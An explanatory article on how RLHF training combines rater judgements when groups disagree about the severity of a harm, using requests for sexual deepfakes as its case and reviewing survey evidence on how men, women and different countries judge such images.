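# Preference aggregation when groups judge the severity of a harm very differently

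## How ratings become model behaviour

Preference-based alignment means training an AI model to produce the outputs that human ratings favour. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays people, known as raters, to judge a model's outputs, then adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version, in which OpenAI used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

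The method runs into trouble when raters disagree about whether complying with a request would do harm, or about how much. Sexual deepfakes, which are synthetic sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent, are a clear case. Women tend to judge them more harshly than men do, and judgements also differ between countries. The person depicted is usually neither the user nor one of the raters. A single model still has to comply or refuse, and whoever designs the training decides, deliberately or by default, whose judgement it follows.

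### From prompts to ratings

Training starts with prompts, the requests the model will respond to. The developer takes them from real use or has people write them, then generates two or more outputs for each. Disagreement can already be lost at this stage, because the ratings can't record disagreement about requests that were left out. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a large open dataset of ratings published by NVIDIA. Before collecting preferences, they filtered out tasks involving harmful or illegal content, profanity, stereotypes or personal information. This would almost certainly have removed a request for a sexual deepfake. Such filtering is sensible for a general-purpose dataset, but a model trained on it has to learn how to handle these requests from another source.

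Next the developer chooses raters, and the right choice depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts, including what the community thinks. Or they can have authority of their own, as representatives of the public. OpenAI's early project mostly fits the first role. Coyne reports that it counted against candidates if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "a specific group of people" rather than to human values in general. Anthropic, in a project of the same year, did not screen raters for agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A dissenting score is a mistake if raters stand in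 for the designers, but it is part of what the developer set out to measure if they represent the public.

Only a few raters see any given output, and each rater sees a tiny part of an endless supply of outputs. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where theory usually assumes that every voter ranks the same short list of candidates. If 40% of a population would prefer the model to comply with some request, a majority of three randomly drawn raters will still favour compliance about 35% of the time. A real division of opinion can therefore look like a clear verdict in either direction.

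Some raters are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm judgements raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers have no obvious way to screen for it in advance. It is not yet known whether removing such raters improves the model.

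Coyne points out that "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" call for different kinds of judgement, and that many real instructions don't specify which kind the developer wants, so raters have to guess. Some of the recorded disagreement therefore comes from raters interpreting the question differently. Raters usually compare two outputs and mark one as slightly better, better or much better, which records at least roughly how strongly they feel. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-step and eight-step versions of this scale; an even number of steps leaves no room for a tie.

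### Combining the ratings

How often raters disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts. They found disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale, even a 4 against a 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted only pairs where raters preferred opposite outputs, and left out those on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. They found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Most of these disputes were about length, format or an ambiguous request, and only about one divided pair in twenty involved a choice between an answer and a refusal. So most of what researchers know about handling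 disagreement comes from milder disputes than those about sexual deepfakes.

Developers usually combine ratings by taking the majority's choice. Lambert reports that they also most commonly reduce the rating scale to a "chosen" and a "rejected" output, which discards how strongly each rater felt. A rater who finds refusal slightly better and a rater who finds compliance appalling then have identical records. Meta used a measure of preference strength when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

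Many developers also filter out samples on which raters disagree widely. NVIDIA removed about 10% of the samples from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), because raters differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, though the paper acknowledges that such gaps can reflect real differences in preference. For the newer dataset, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to +3, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart.

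Suppose five raters compare a refusal with a compliant answer. Three find the refusal much better (−3) and two find the compliant answer slightly better (+1). The filter keeps only the three −3 scores, so the dataset records a strong, unanimous preference. If only three people had rated the pair, with scores of −3, −3 and +1, the filter would have deleted it. Pairs whose average rounds to zero stay in the published data, but Wang and colleagues did not train on them. They report very high agreement between raters (0.89, where 1 is perfect) and attribute this partly to the filtering.

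A filter that gives less weight to raters who disagree with the others is mostly reasonable for judgements of helpfulness, since a rater who overlooked an error in code should not count for much. But the filter cannot distinguish a careless rater from one who judges a harm to be much worse than the others do.

A rule that keeps only one winning response can discard another that most raters find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts on local topics, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses each won acceptance from two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues read this as evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, but the evidence is weak, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random, independent acceptances at that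 rate would produce a figure of about 80%. Still, we can't tell from a vote for refusal whether the voter would also have accepted compliance.

### From ratings to behaviour

The developer now trains a reward model on the chosen and rejected outputs. This second AI model gives any output a single score, including outputs that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig argue that research on RLHF has focused almost entirely on making these scores carry over to new outputs, and has neglected how to combine the judgments of people who disagree. A single score cannot show how much raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training a reward model on combined helpfulness ratings from one to five. The average gap between its scores for the two outputs was 1.57 where raters agreed, 1.22 where they were divided, and 0.86 where most had called the pair a tie. So the reward model scored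 contested pairs more like agreed pairs than like ties. Training on every individual rating instead of the combined labels did not fix this.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that basic DPO gives every pair equal weight, however strongly the raters felt.

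With a reward model, the last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this process ends up when raters are divided between two outputs. Let *p* be the share of raters who prefer output *y*, let π_ref(*y*) be the starting model's probability of producing it, and let β be the size of the penalty. The ideal result of training, under RLHF or DPO, is then

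π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/β)

Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If two outputs start out equally likely, raters split 80–20 between them and β is 0.1, the ratio of four to one becomes four to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the model gives the majority's output 99.9999% of the time. With a 55–45 split, the model gives the majority's output about 88% of the time at a β of 0.1, and practically always at a β of 0.01. Real training may stop short of this theoretical result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also shows that an output with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, however many raters favour it.

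This sharpening looks like a defect when a political question has several defensible answers, but less clearly so when the model must either comply or refuse. A model that complied with one deepfake request in five, at random, would exactly match a 20% minority who favour complying, but it would leave the people depicted unprotected. Most people probably want a fairly consistent answer to such requests, though they disagree about which answer it should be.

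AI models now supply some of the judgements that human raters once did. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for one by an AI model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares outputs against written principles, so the people who write the principles settle much of the disagreement before any rating begins. Lambert adds that companies still value human data highly. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found limited detail on how these companies choose and train raters, and little on how they select prompts or filter data. NVIDIA's filters are visible because it publishes its data, but outsiders cannot tell whether training the most widely used models removes disagreement in the same places.

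### Severity and three aggregation rules

Severity is how bad a person judges a harm to be, as distinct from whether they judge it harmful at all. Two raters can agree that an image is harmful while one thinks it distasteful and the other thinks it ruinous. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision, and the main candidates differ in what they do with severity:

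- Under a majority rule, the option that more raters favour wins, however strongly each side feels.
- Under an intensity-weighted rule, the option with the larger total of preference strength wins, however many people are on each side.
- Under a rights-based rule, the developer first removes any option that violates a protected claim, such as a person's claim to control sexual images of themselves, and ratings decide only among the options that remain.

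### Four test requests

These rules can be compared by applying each to the same four invented requests. For each request, 100 raters, 50 women and 50 men, score compliance against refusal on a scale from −10 (very strongly prefer refusal) to +10 (very strongly prefer compliance). Each score is a net judgement that reflects both how severe the rater thinks the harm is and any value the rater sees in the model doing as the user asks.

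| Request | What the user asks for | Raters who prefer refusal | Raters who prefer compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAKING | A sexual image of a named person who has not consented | 48 women at −9, 42 men at −7 | 2 women at +1, 8 men at +2 |
| FINDING | Help in locating existing sexual deepfakes of a celebrity | 30 women at −6, 15 men at −4 | 20 women at +1, 35 men at +4 |
| FICTION | An explicit scene between invented adults | 30 raters from one country at −9 | The other 70 raters at +3 |
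| PARODY | A sexual image of an unpopular politician | 20 raters at −6 | 80 raters at +2 |

MAKING is the central case. In FINDING, the images already exist, and opinion divides within each sex as well as between the sexes. FICTION depicts no real person, and the two camps divide by nationality. PARODY involves a real person, as MAKING does, but many of the raters may dislike that person.

The numbers are more sharply divided than those in real surveys, so that the aggregation rules give different results where realistic figures might produce the same one. The set-up also preserves more disagreement than real training does, because all 100 raters judge every request and every score reaches the aggregation rule unchanged.

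## How men and women judge sexual deepfakes

People disagree in degree when they would all allow or all forbid an act but differ over how bad it is, as most men and women do in the invented figures for MAKING. They disagree in direction when one group would allow what the other would forbid, as the male and female majorities do in FINDING. Disagreement in degree doesn't change the majority's verdict, but disagreement in direction can make it depend on how many of the raters are men.

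The survey evidence is indirect because researchers have asked whether an act should be a crime, whether it is acceptable and how much it harms the victim, but not whether an AI model should help with it. Someone who thinks watching a sexual deepfake should be legal may still want a model to refuse to find one. Too few non-binary people took part for separate analysis, so the comparisons are essentially between men and women.

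### Making and sharing

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest survey, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Only 28% already knew at least a little about deepfake pornography, but everyone read a short description of it before scoring a series of acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) through 0 (not sure) to +2 (definitely should be a crime).

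Women gave higher scores than men for every act involving deepfakes. The smallest gap, 0.37 points, was for paying someone to make a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person. But both sexes' average scores were above zero for every act, so men as a group also leaned towards making all of them crimes.

A gap of 0.37 points is small compared with the differences between individuals. Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), was 0.28. If the answers followed a bell curve, a woman picked at random would score the act higher than a man picked at random about 58% of the time, against 50% if there were no gap. A developer could not predict a rater's answer with much confidence from sex alone.

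Respondents judged fake images somewhat less serious than real ones, especially when the images had not been shared. They scored filming or photographing a person without consent 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake, but sharing real images only 0.27 points higher than sharing fake ones. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) similarly found that condemnation was strong overall among 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but weaker for content made purely for personal use than for content meant for distribution.

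Averages cannot show how many people take each side. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) come closer to counting them in *Violation of my body*. They asked 315 adults in the United States to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios varied by maker (a partner or a stranger), content (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and motive (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each respondent saw three of the 18 combinations and judged five things someone might do with each video.

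| What someone does with the video | Share calling it unacceptable (median across scenarios) | Men's odds of giving a more accepting rating, relative to other respondents' (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Creates it | 89.5% | 2.45 (1.45–4.15) |
| Shares it privately | 94.4% | 2.12 (1.21–3.70) |
| Shares it publicly | 94.4% | 1.77 (0.88–3.55) |
| Reshares it publicly | 94.2% | 1.41 (0.75–2.66) |
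| Seeks it out | 52.8% | 1.51 (0.76–2.99) |

The other respondents were nearly all women. If 90% of women called creation unacceptable, an odds ratio of 2.45 would mean that roughly 79% of men did too. That is a noticeable difference, but a large majority of both sexes would still agree. The ratio compares odds, so it does not mean that 2.45 times as many men accepted the act. For the last three acts, the interval includes 1, so the gap could be due to chance. Hardly anyone of either sex accepted public sharing or resharing, which is probably one reason the results for those two acts are inconclusive.

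These figures also cover the non-sexual videos, but the sexual scenarios support the same reading. The most tolerated sexual scenario was a partner making the video for sexual pleasure, which 82% of respondents still called unacceptable. If half of the people who saw this scenario were men, at least 64% of those men must have called it unacceptable, even if every woman did.

Much of the gap between men and women over creating sexual deepfakes comes from attitudes to partners. Men's odds of giving a more accepting rating were about six times as high when the maker was a partner rather than a stranger, while other respondents' odds were less than twice as high. When a stranger made a sexual video in order to do harm, Brigham and colleagues found no clear gap between the sexes, though their estimate is very imprecise. A few respondents said they would feel flattered if a partner made a sexual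 video of them, and most of those who accepted one as a compliment or as part of a partner's fantasy were men. Others objected even to a video that nobody else would see, which one respondent called "a violation of my body".

Other respondents also distinguished more sharply than men did between sexual and non-sexual content. Their odds of giving a more accepting rating were almost 11 times as high for a video of themselves saying something as for one of a sexual act, compared with about three times as high for men. So the gap isn't only due to men being more relaxed about fake videos in general.

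Umbach and colleagues also sorted 1,296 written comments by theme. Condemnation appeared in 47.9% of women's comments and 38.2% of men's, but men were slightly more likely to call for punishment or justice. The two people who sorted the comments agreed only a little more often than chance (a median kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement), so both findings are weak evidence.

### Whose image it is

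Men and women might give different scores only because they picture different victims. Eaton, Scott and colleagues, in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, avoided this problem by showing people a specific victim. In November 2024 they surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, showing each one an AI-generated nude image of a woman or a man. Participants had to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from the person's social media page, used an app to remove the clothes and shared the result on the same platform. They rated the harm to the victim from 1 to 5.

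| Average harm rating | Female victim | Male victim | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From creating the image | 4.17 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 3.98 |
| From sharing the image | 4.22 | 4.07 | 4.28 | 4.01 |

Participants thought the same act slightly less harmful when the victim was a man. People in an earlier test had found some of the images more attractive or realistic than others, but the difference remained after Eaton and colleagues adjusted for this.

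The participant's own sex made nearly twice as much difference as the victim's. The gap between women's and men's ratings was about the same whether the victim was male or female, so women rated the harm to a male victim higher than men did. This counts against the idea that women are simply siding with other women. Men also held perpetrators slightly less responsible, but the two sexes did not differ significantly in how much they blamed victims.

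These scores also suggest a disagreement in degree. Men's average for creation is well above the scale's midpoint of 3. If scores followed a bell curve, about 10% of men and 4% of women would fall below the midpoint. These percentages are rough because real scores cluster near the top of the scale. Still, with averages this high, any realistic distribution would put most men and most women on the serious-harm side of the midpoint.

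Fame may matter as well as sex, though the findings conflict. Dean Fido, Jaya Rao and Craig Harper (2022) varied the victim's identity in an earlier experiment. According to Brigham and colleagues, participants judged deepfakes of celebrities to be less harmful and less criminal, particularly when the celebrity was a man. Umbach and colleagues report that women in that experiment also saw greater harm to victims than men did. In their own 2023 survey of ten countries, however, scores for viewing or paying for a deepfake differed by only 0.03 points between celebrities and ordinary people. Henry and colleagues found that people object more to deepfakes of an intimate partner than to deepfakes of a celebrity. This may be compatible with the 2023 survey, because most ordinary people are not the maker's partner, and people may object more to deepfakes of a partner because they betray trust.

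### Who is targeted and who suffers

Women may judge deepfakes more severely because they are the usual victims. The public material fits this explanation. Eaton and colleagues cite a 2020 count by the detection company Sensity, in which 96% of the deepfakes it found were sexual and most of those showed women. Döring and Le (2026) add that in studies of social media discussions, people who post as victims are mostly women and those who post as perpetrators are mostly men.

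In general surveys, though, men report more victimisation. The latest figures come from a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18. This included making or altering intimate images with AI without consent, sharing them, and threatening to release them. Almost 87% of victims reported at least one effect on their lives. Women reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety and harm to their mental and physical health.

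Umbach and colleagues had found the same pattern at lower rates in 2023, when 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made a deepfake of them. They asked only about videos, so comparing the two surveys would exaggerate any growth in the problem. Men were also more likely to report making deepfakes (1.5% against 0.6%).

One possible reason why men report more victimisation is sexual extortion, or sextortion, which means threatening to share intimate images unless the victim pays or complies. The New Daily (2024) reports a survey in which 18.8% of Australian men and 13.1% of Australian women had experienced it. An extortionist has to tell the victim that an image exists but may never post it, so these cases would show up in surveys but not in counts of public websites.

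By contrast, a woman may never find out about an image of her that someone makes for private gratification or passes around a closed forum. Famous women, who appear in much of the public material, are also unlikely to be on a survey panel. Men were almost twice as likely as women to say they were quite familiar with deepfake pornography, so they may have been quicker to identify a fake image of themselves as a deepfake.

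These biases probably don't fully explain the men's reports. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in which more of the people who had shared sexual deepfakes said they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%). The perpetrators' accounts match the victims', although both are self-reports.

The survey had 7,231 respondents in the same three countries as the RMIT study and the study by Henry and colleagues. All three publications appear to use the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The description of the wider project, RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, lists Google's Trust & Safety research team as a partner.

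### Why women judge them more severely

Personal experience of deepfakes cannot explain much of the gap in severity ratings, because men report more of it and there are too few victims. In the 2023 survey, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims. Even if every victim had scored an act four points higher than everyone else, the full width of the scale, the average would have risen by less than 0.1.

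Wider experience could still matter. *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that women experience technology-facilitated sexual violence, such as online sexual harassment and the abuse of real images, far more often than men. Someone with that experience might well see a deepfake as part of a familiar pattern. Fear could have a similar effect even without direct experience. A Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim without knowing it.

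Expected consequences seem a better explanation. Döring and Le argue that society polices women's sexuality more harshly than men's, so a fabricated sexual image can ruin a woman's reputation, isolate her and silence her in ways that have no equivalent for men. The worse effects that women reported in the RMIT study are consistent with this. The damage does not seem to depend on viewers believing that the image is real. Brigham and colleagues note that Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace (2021) found that labelling videos as fake reduced the perceived harm of non-sexual deepfakes but not of sexual ones.

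If the consequences do differ for male and female victims, some of the apparent disagreement is not real. In the scenarios from Brigham and colleagues, men judged a video of a man and women judged a video of a woman, so a man's mild score and a woman's severe one could both be accurate. A developer who averaged them would overstate the harm to male victims and understate the harm to female ones. Most of the people in the images that circulate publicly are women.

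This cannot be the whole explanation either, because women saw more harm than men did even when Eaton and colleagues showed them the same victim. The remaining gap is a real disagreement, but we cannot tell from the survey evidence whether women know more about what such abuse does to people, men play it down, or the two sexes use the scale differently.

### Viewing and seeking out

Men and women differed more over viewing sexual deepfakes than over paying for them. Umbach and colleagues found that women scored viewing 0.58 points higher than men did when the images showed celebrities and 0.57 points higher when they showed ordinary people, with a *d* of about 0.4 in both cases. Respondents as a whole scored distributing a deepfake only 0.68 points higher than viewing one. Both sexes still leaned on average towards making viewing a crime, but viewing had the lowest score of any of the acts,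 so a smaller shift in scores would reverse that result.

Dividing the gap of 0.58 by its *d* of 0.41 gives a rough estimate of how divided people were. The standard deviation is about 1.4, the same as if answers were spread evenly over all five options. For answers to vary that much, at least one respondent in eight must have said that viewing should not be a crime. Men were probably over-represented in this minority, but the averages don't show by how much.

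Brigham and colleagues found an even clearer contrast between sharing and seeking out. They compared reactions to a partner's sexual deepfake with reactions to a genuine intimate image from a relationship. Of 151 respondents, 145 called it totally unacceptable to post either kind publicly without consent, but only 45 of 154 said the same about searching for either.

When opinion is this divided, a modest gap between the sexes can produce opposite majorities. Suppose 58% of women and 48% of men called seeking out a video unacceptable. The odds ratio would be about 1.5, as in the table above, and the average would be close to the 53% that the study found. The odds ratio for creation is larger, but most women and most men still call creation unacceptable because so few people accept it.

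The example shows what could happen, but the study did not establish that it does. The difference between men and women over seeking out deepfakes was not statistically significant, and the 53% includes videos of people playing sport or talking. Respondents were less accepting of searches for sexual videos, so most men and most women may agree that seeking out a sexual deepfake is wrong.

Hedrih reports that 29% of men and 8% of women had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, most often out of curiosity. Among those who had, men were more likely to feel amused or aroused, while women were more likely to feel empathy for the person depicted and disgust at the creator.

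People who view sexual deepfakes have a reason to judge viewing leniently, but this probably explains only part of the gap between men and women. In the 2023 survey, 9.9% of men and 2.8% of women said they had viewed celebrity deepfakes. Even if viewers and non-viewers had given scores at opposite ends of the scale, the difference in viewing rates would account for only about half of the 0.58-point gap. The true share of viewers may be higher, since only people who already knew something about deepfakes answered the question. Going by the later figures, viewing could also explain more of the gap.

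Men and women disagree mostly in degree about making and sharing sexual deepfakes. MAKING, in which 96% of women and 84% of men prefer refusal, reflects this fairly realistically. On viewing and seeking out deepfakes, they come closer to taking opposite sides, but no survey has shown a split as sharp as the one in FINDING, where 60% of women and only 30% of men prefer refusal. A developer who recruits too many men as raters would probably still get a majority against making sexual deepfakes, though with milder scores. For requests to find them, the balance of men and women among the raters could decide the outcome.

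## How judgements of severity differ between countries

People in very different countries agree that sharing someone's sexual photos without consent is a serious harm, but they agree much less about other sexual content, insults and rumours, and which images count as intimate. Most of the international research concerns real photographs or online harassment in general, so conclusions about sexual deepfakes are partly inferred.

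### How people rank harms

For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to terrorism. Respondents imagined seeing each kind on Facebook, then gave the fine they would impose on the person who posted it and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. They could enter zero if they saw no harm, and there was no upper limit. Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to a common range and averaged the two sums to measure severity.

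They then put the 66 harms in order for each country, from mildest to worst. In all eight countries, severity rose along a roughly exponential curve:

severity = *A* × e^(*kx*)

Here *x* is a harm's position, counting up from the mildest, *A* sets the starting level and *k* sets how fast severity grows. *k* ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam, so each step up the ranking added about 1.5% to severity in India and about 3% in Vietnam. The gaps widen towards the top, so the worst harms stand out more than their rank suggests. This is more useful to know than that a rising curve fits well, which is expected because a sorted list always rises.

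Most of this did not show up on an ordinary rating scale. Respondents also rated how upsetting they found each item, in five steps from "not at all" to "extremely". Americans' score for the worst item was only 1.88 times their score for the mildest, but in money the ratio was almost 15. Someone who has already rated one item extremely upsetting can't rate another as far worse. The surveys of deepfakes, and most of the ratings that developers collect, use short scales like this one.

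The order of the harms also differed between countries, including the position of sexual content:

| Country | Median rank of sexual content (1 = most severe, 66 = least) | Severity of the worst harm relative to the mildest, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| India | 30.5 | 2.7 |
| Philippines | 32 | 6.2 |
| United States | 32 | 6.6 |
| Indonesia | 37.5 | 5.1 |
| Turkey | 37.5 | 7.0 |
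| Brazil | 39.5 | 4.5 |
| Vietnam | 43.5 | 7.5 |

The fitted curve can understate the extremes, as the American ratio of almost 15 shows.

Egypt and Vietnam, at opposite ends of this table, also had the least similar rankings overall, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order. India and the Philippines had the most similar, at 0.89. Some of the difference is noise, because each respondent saw only half the list and each item received only about 100 ratings per country. But noise should affect every pair of countries about equally, so it can't easily explain why some pairs match much better than others.

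Within adult sexual content, countries disagreed most about material that need not have a victim. The highest and lowest country rankings of adult sexual activity were 43 places apart, as were those of sexually explicit language. Intimate images of adults shared without consent were not among the 18 kinds of content whose rankings differed by 33 places or more. They ranked relatively high in Egypt and relatively low in Brazil and the United States, but people who ranked them low may still have thought the harm severe, since the list also included terrorism, child abuse and the sale of human organs.

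The FICTION test request is therefore more likely than the MAKING request to divide raters by country. Jiang and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons, and they warn against guessing those reasons from stereotypes about national cultures.

### Country compared with sex

*Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, by Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues, directly compared the influence of country and sex. The researchers surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands. Respondents imagined someone sharing sexual photos taken without their permission, spreading malicious rumours about them, sending them malicious messages from fake accounts, or insulting them. For each case they rated, from 1 to 5, their concern for their psychological wellbeing, their safety and their family's reputation, and whether they considered it sexual harassment.

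The sexual photos scored highest, averaging 4.20 out of 5, against 3.42 for rumours, 3.20 for malicious messages and 2.93 for insults. People in all the countries considered the photos seriously harmful. Ratings of insults and rumours varied more between countries, and Americans usually rated them less harmful than people elsewhere did. This contrast may be partly due to the scale, because an average as high as 4.20 leaves less room for countries to differ.

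Average ratings across all 16 items ranged from 2.79 in the United States and 2.80 in Russia to 3.98 in Colombia. Country was the best predictor of how much harm a person saw, followed by gender. American women averaged 2.99, for example, while Chinese men averaged 3.47. But no characteristic explained more than about 18% of the variation in any rating, so people within each country still differed widely.

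Im, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2022) analysed the same survey separately in *Women's Perspectives on Harm and Justice after Online Harassment* and found that women gave higher ratings than men in all 16 combinations of scenario and harm. For the sexual photos, the gap was 0.51 points for personal safety, 0.41 for psychological wellbeing, 0.29 for sexual harassment and 0.26 for family reputation. Schoenebeck and colleagues report that women also saw more harm than men within each country. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women from a single country therefore corrects for sex but not for country, which may be a larger source of disagreement.

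People who saw more harm did not always want more done. Respondents also rated how desirable they found seven responses by the platform, such as removing the content, banning the offender or requiring an apology. Russians gave almost the lowest harm ratings but the second-highest support for these responses, averaging 4.03. Indians gave the second-highest harm ratings, but their support averaged only 3.70. A developer who asks only about severity could misjudge how strongly raters want a model to refuse.

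### Attitudes to deepfakes in ten countries

In their international survey, Umbach and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a deepfake of them without permission. National averages ranged only from 1.4 in Denmark and Spain to 1.8 in Australia, South Korea and the United States, and the median was 1 in every country. The widest gap between countries, 0.4 points, was close to the overall gap between men and women, 0.34 points.

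This is good evidence that people in all ten countries think victims have reason to be upset. It is weaker evidence that they judge the harm equally severe, because answers so close to the bottom of the scale had little room to differ. The sample also includes no countries in South Asia, the Middle East or Africa, where attitudes might differ most. Six of the countries are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Mexico, South Korea and the United States.

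Opinion on viewing deepfakes was less settled. In every country, the average response leaned towards making each act a crime, including viewing. But the median for viewing was −0.5 in most countries, slightly below "not sure". A minority who strongly favoured criminalising viewing probably pulled the averages up, while the typical respondent was undecided or mildly opposed.

South Korea shows how much a country's apparent severity can depend on the question. Among South Koreans who left open comments, 55.3% called for stronger laws on deepfakes, whereas only about a quarter of commenters across all ten countries raised punishment or justice at all. Yet 25.7% of the South Korean comments counted as condemnation, the lowest share of any country, compared with 60.8% in France. People who demand harsher punishment presumably disapprove, so South Korean and French commenters may have expressed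 their disapproval differently. The comments are also a poor guide to national opinion, because only 7.8% of respondents left a relevant one.

There is also no sign that people judge deepfakes more harshly in countries where more people have been victims. Australia and South Korea had the highest rates of reported victimisation, at 3.7% and 3.1%, but they were also among the three countries where people agreed most that others shouldn't be upset. Belgium had the lowest rate, 0.7%, and averaged 1.5 on the same question.

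### Which images count as intimate

These surveys mostly rely on people to recognise a sexual image. In parts of South Asia, a picture without nudity can do comparable damage. Schoenebeck and colleagues quote an activist from the region who had seen honour killings, in which relatives kill someone they accuse of shaming the family, follow from a photograph of a woman with a man. They also cite a case in Pakistan in which a stepson and his friends allegedly shot dead two girls and their mother after someone shared, without consent, a video of the girls enjoying the rain with their family.

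AI-generated images can have the same effect. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45 for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*. One had used an app with a boyfriend to make videos of the two of them kissing and hugging. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that this might lead to divorce. She had agreed to make the videos, so they were not sexual deepfakes in the sense used here, but a stranger could fabricate similar ones without a woman's consent.

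MAKING refers to "a sexual image", and raters in many countries would probably not describe a picture of a named woman embracing a man that way. If nobody thinks to include such a request among the prompts, the ratings cannot show how severely people in Bangladesh or Pakistan would judge it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own list of harms, which comes from the rules of social media platforms and reflects a largely American view. People elsewhere may suffer harms that the list omits.

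"Creep shots", sexualised photos taken of people without their knowledge, ranked relatively high in severity in Egypt but relatively low in India and the Philippines, so countries don't divide simply into permissive Western ones and strict ones elsewhere.

### Reputation, belief and the police

Damage to a family's reputation is one likely reason for the differences. Across all four kinds of harassment, this harm scored 4.09 in India and 4.02 in Colombia but 2.73 in the United States. In the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023), Amna Batool, a co-author of the survey, says damage to a woman's reputation can lead to divorce, abandonment, house arrest or an honour killing. The same image can therefore do more harm in one place than in another, so some of the apparent disagreement may not be real, as with male and female victims.

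Pakistan's average across all 16 ratings was a moderate 3.36, below those of South Korea and China. The average includes insults, rumours and messages as well as sexual images, so it doesn't show that people there take sexual images lightly. An online panel may also have reached few of the women most at risk.

Harm to reputation can also depend on whether people believe a fake. One of the Bangladeshi interviewees, who had travelled around the country for an NGO, said most people didn't know that such content could exist. This makes it hard for a victim to persuade others that an image is fake. Many people in other countries don't know about the technology either. In 2023, 55% of French respondents and 29% of Dutch ones told Umbach and colleagues that they had never heard of deepfake pornography.

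But exposing a fake may not protect the victim. The women told Sultana and colleagues that people blame and judge a woman even when they know the image is false. One participant, a 23-year-old student, said peers had circulated manipulated sexual images of her. She was pressured to resign from her student organisations, and her mother told her to give up her studies. These accounts fit Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace's finding that labelling sexual deepfakes as fake did not reduce their perceived harm.

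The student did not go to the police because she doubted that they could identify the culprits and feared that a complaint would attract publicity and retaliation. Another participant said that officers look at a woman who reports a fake video "like it's your fault". Schoenebeck and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues in which few of 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh had reported abuse to the police, partly because they expected officers to shame them.

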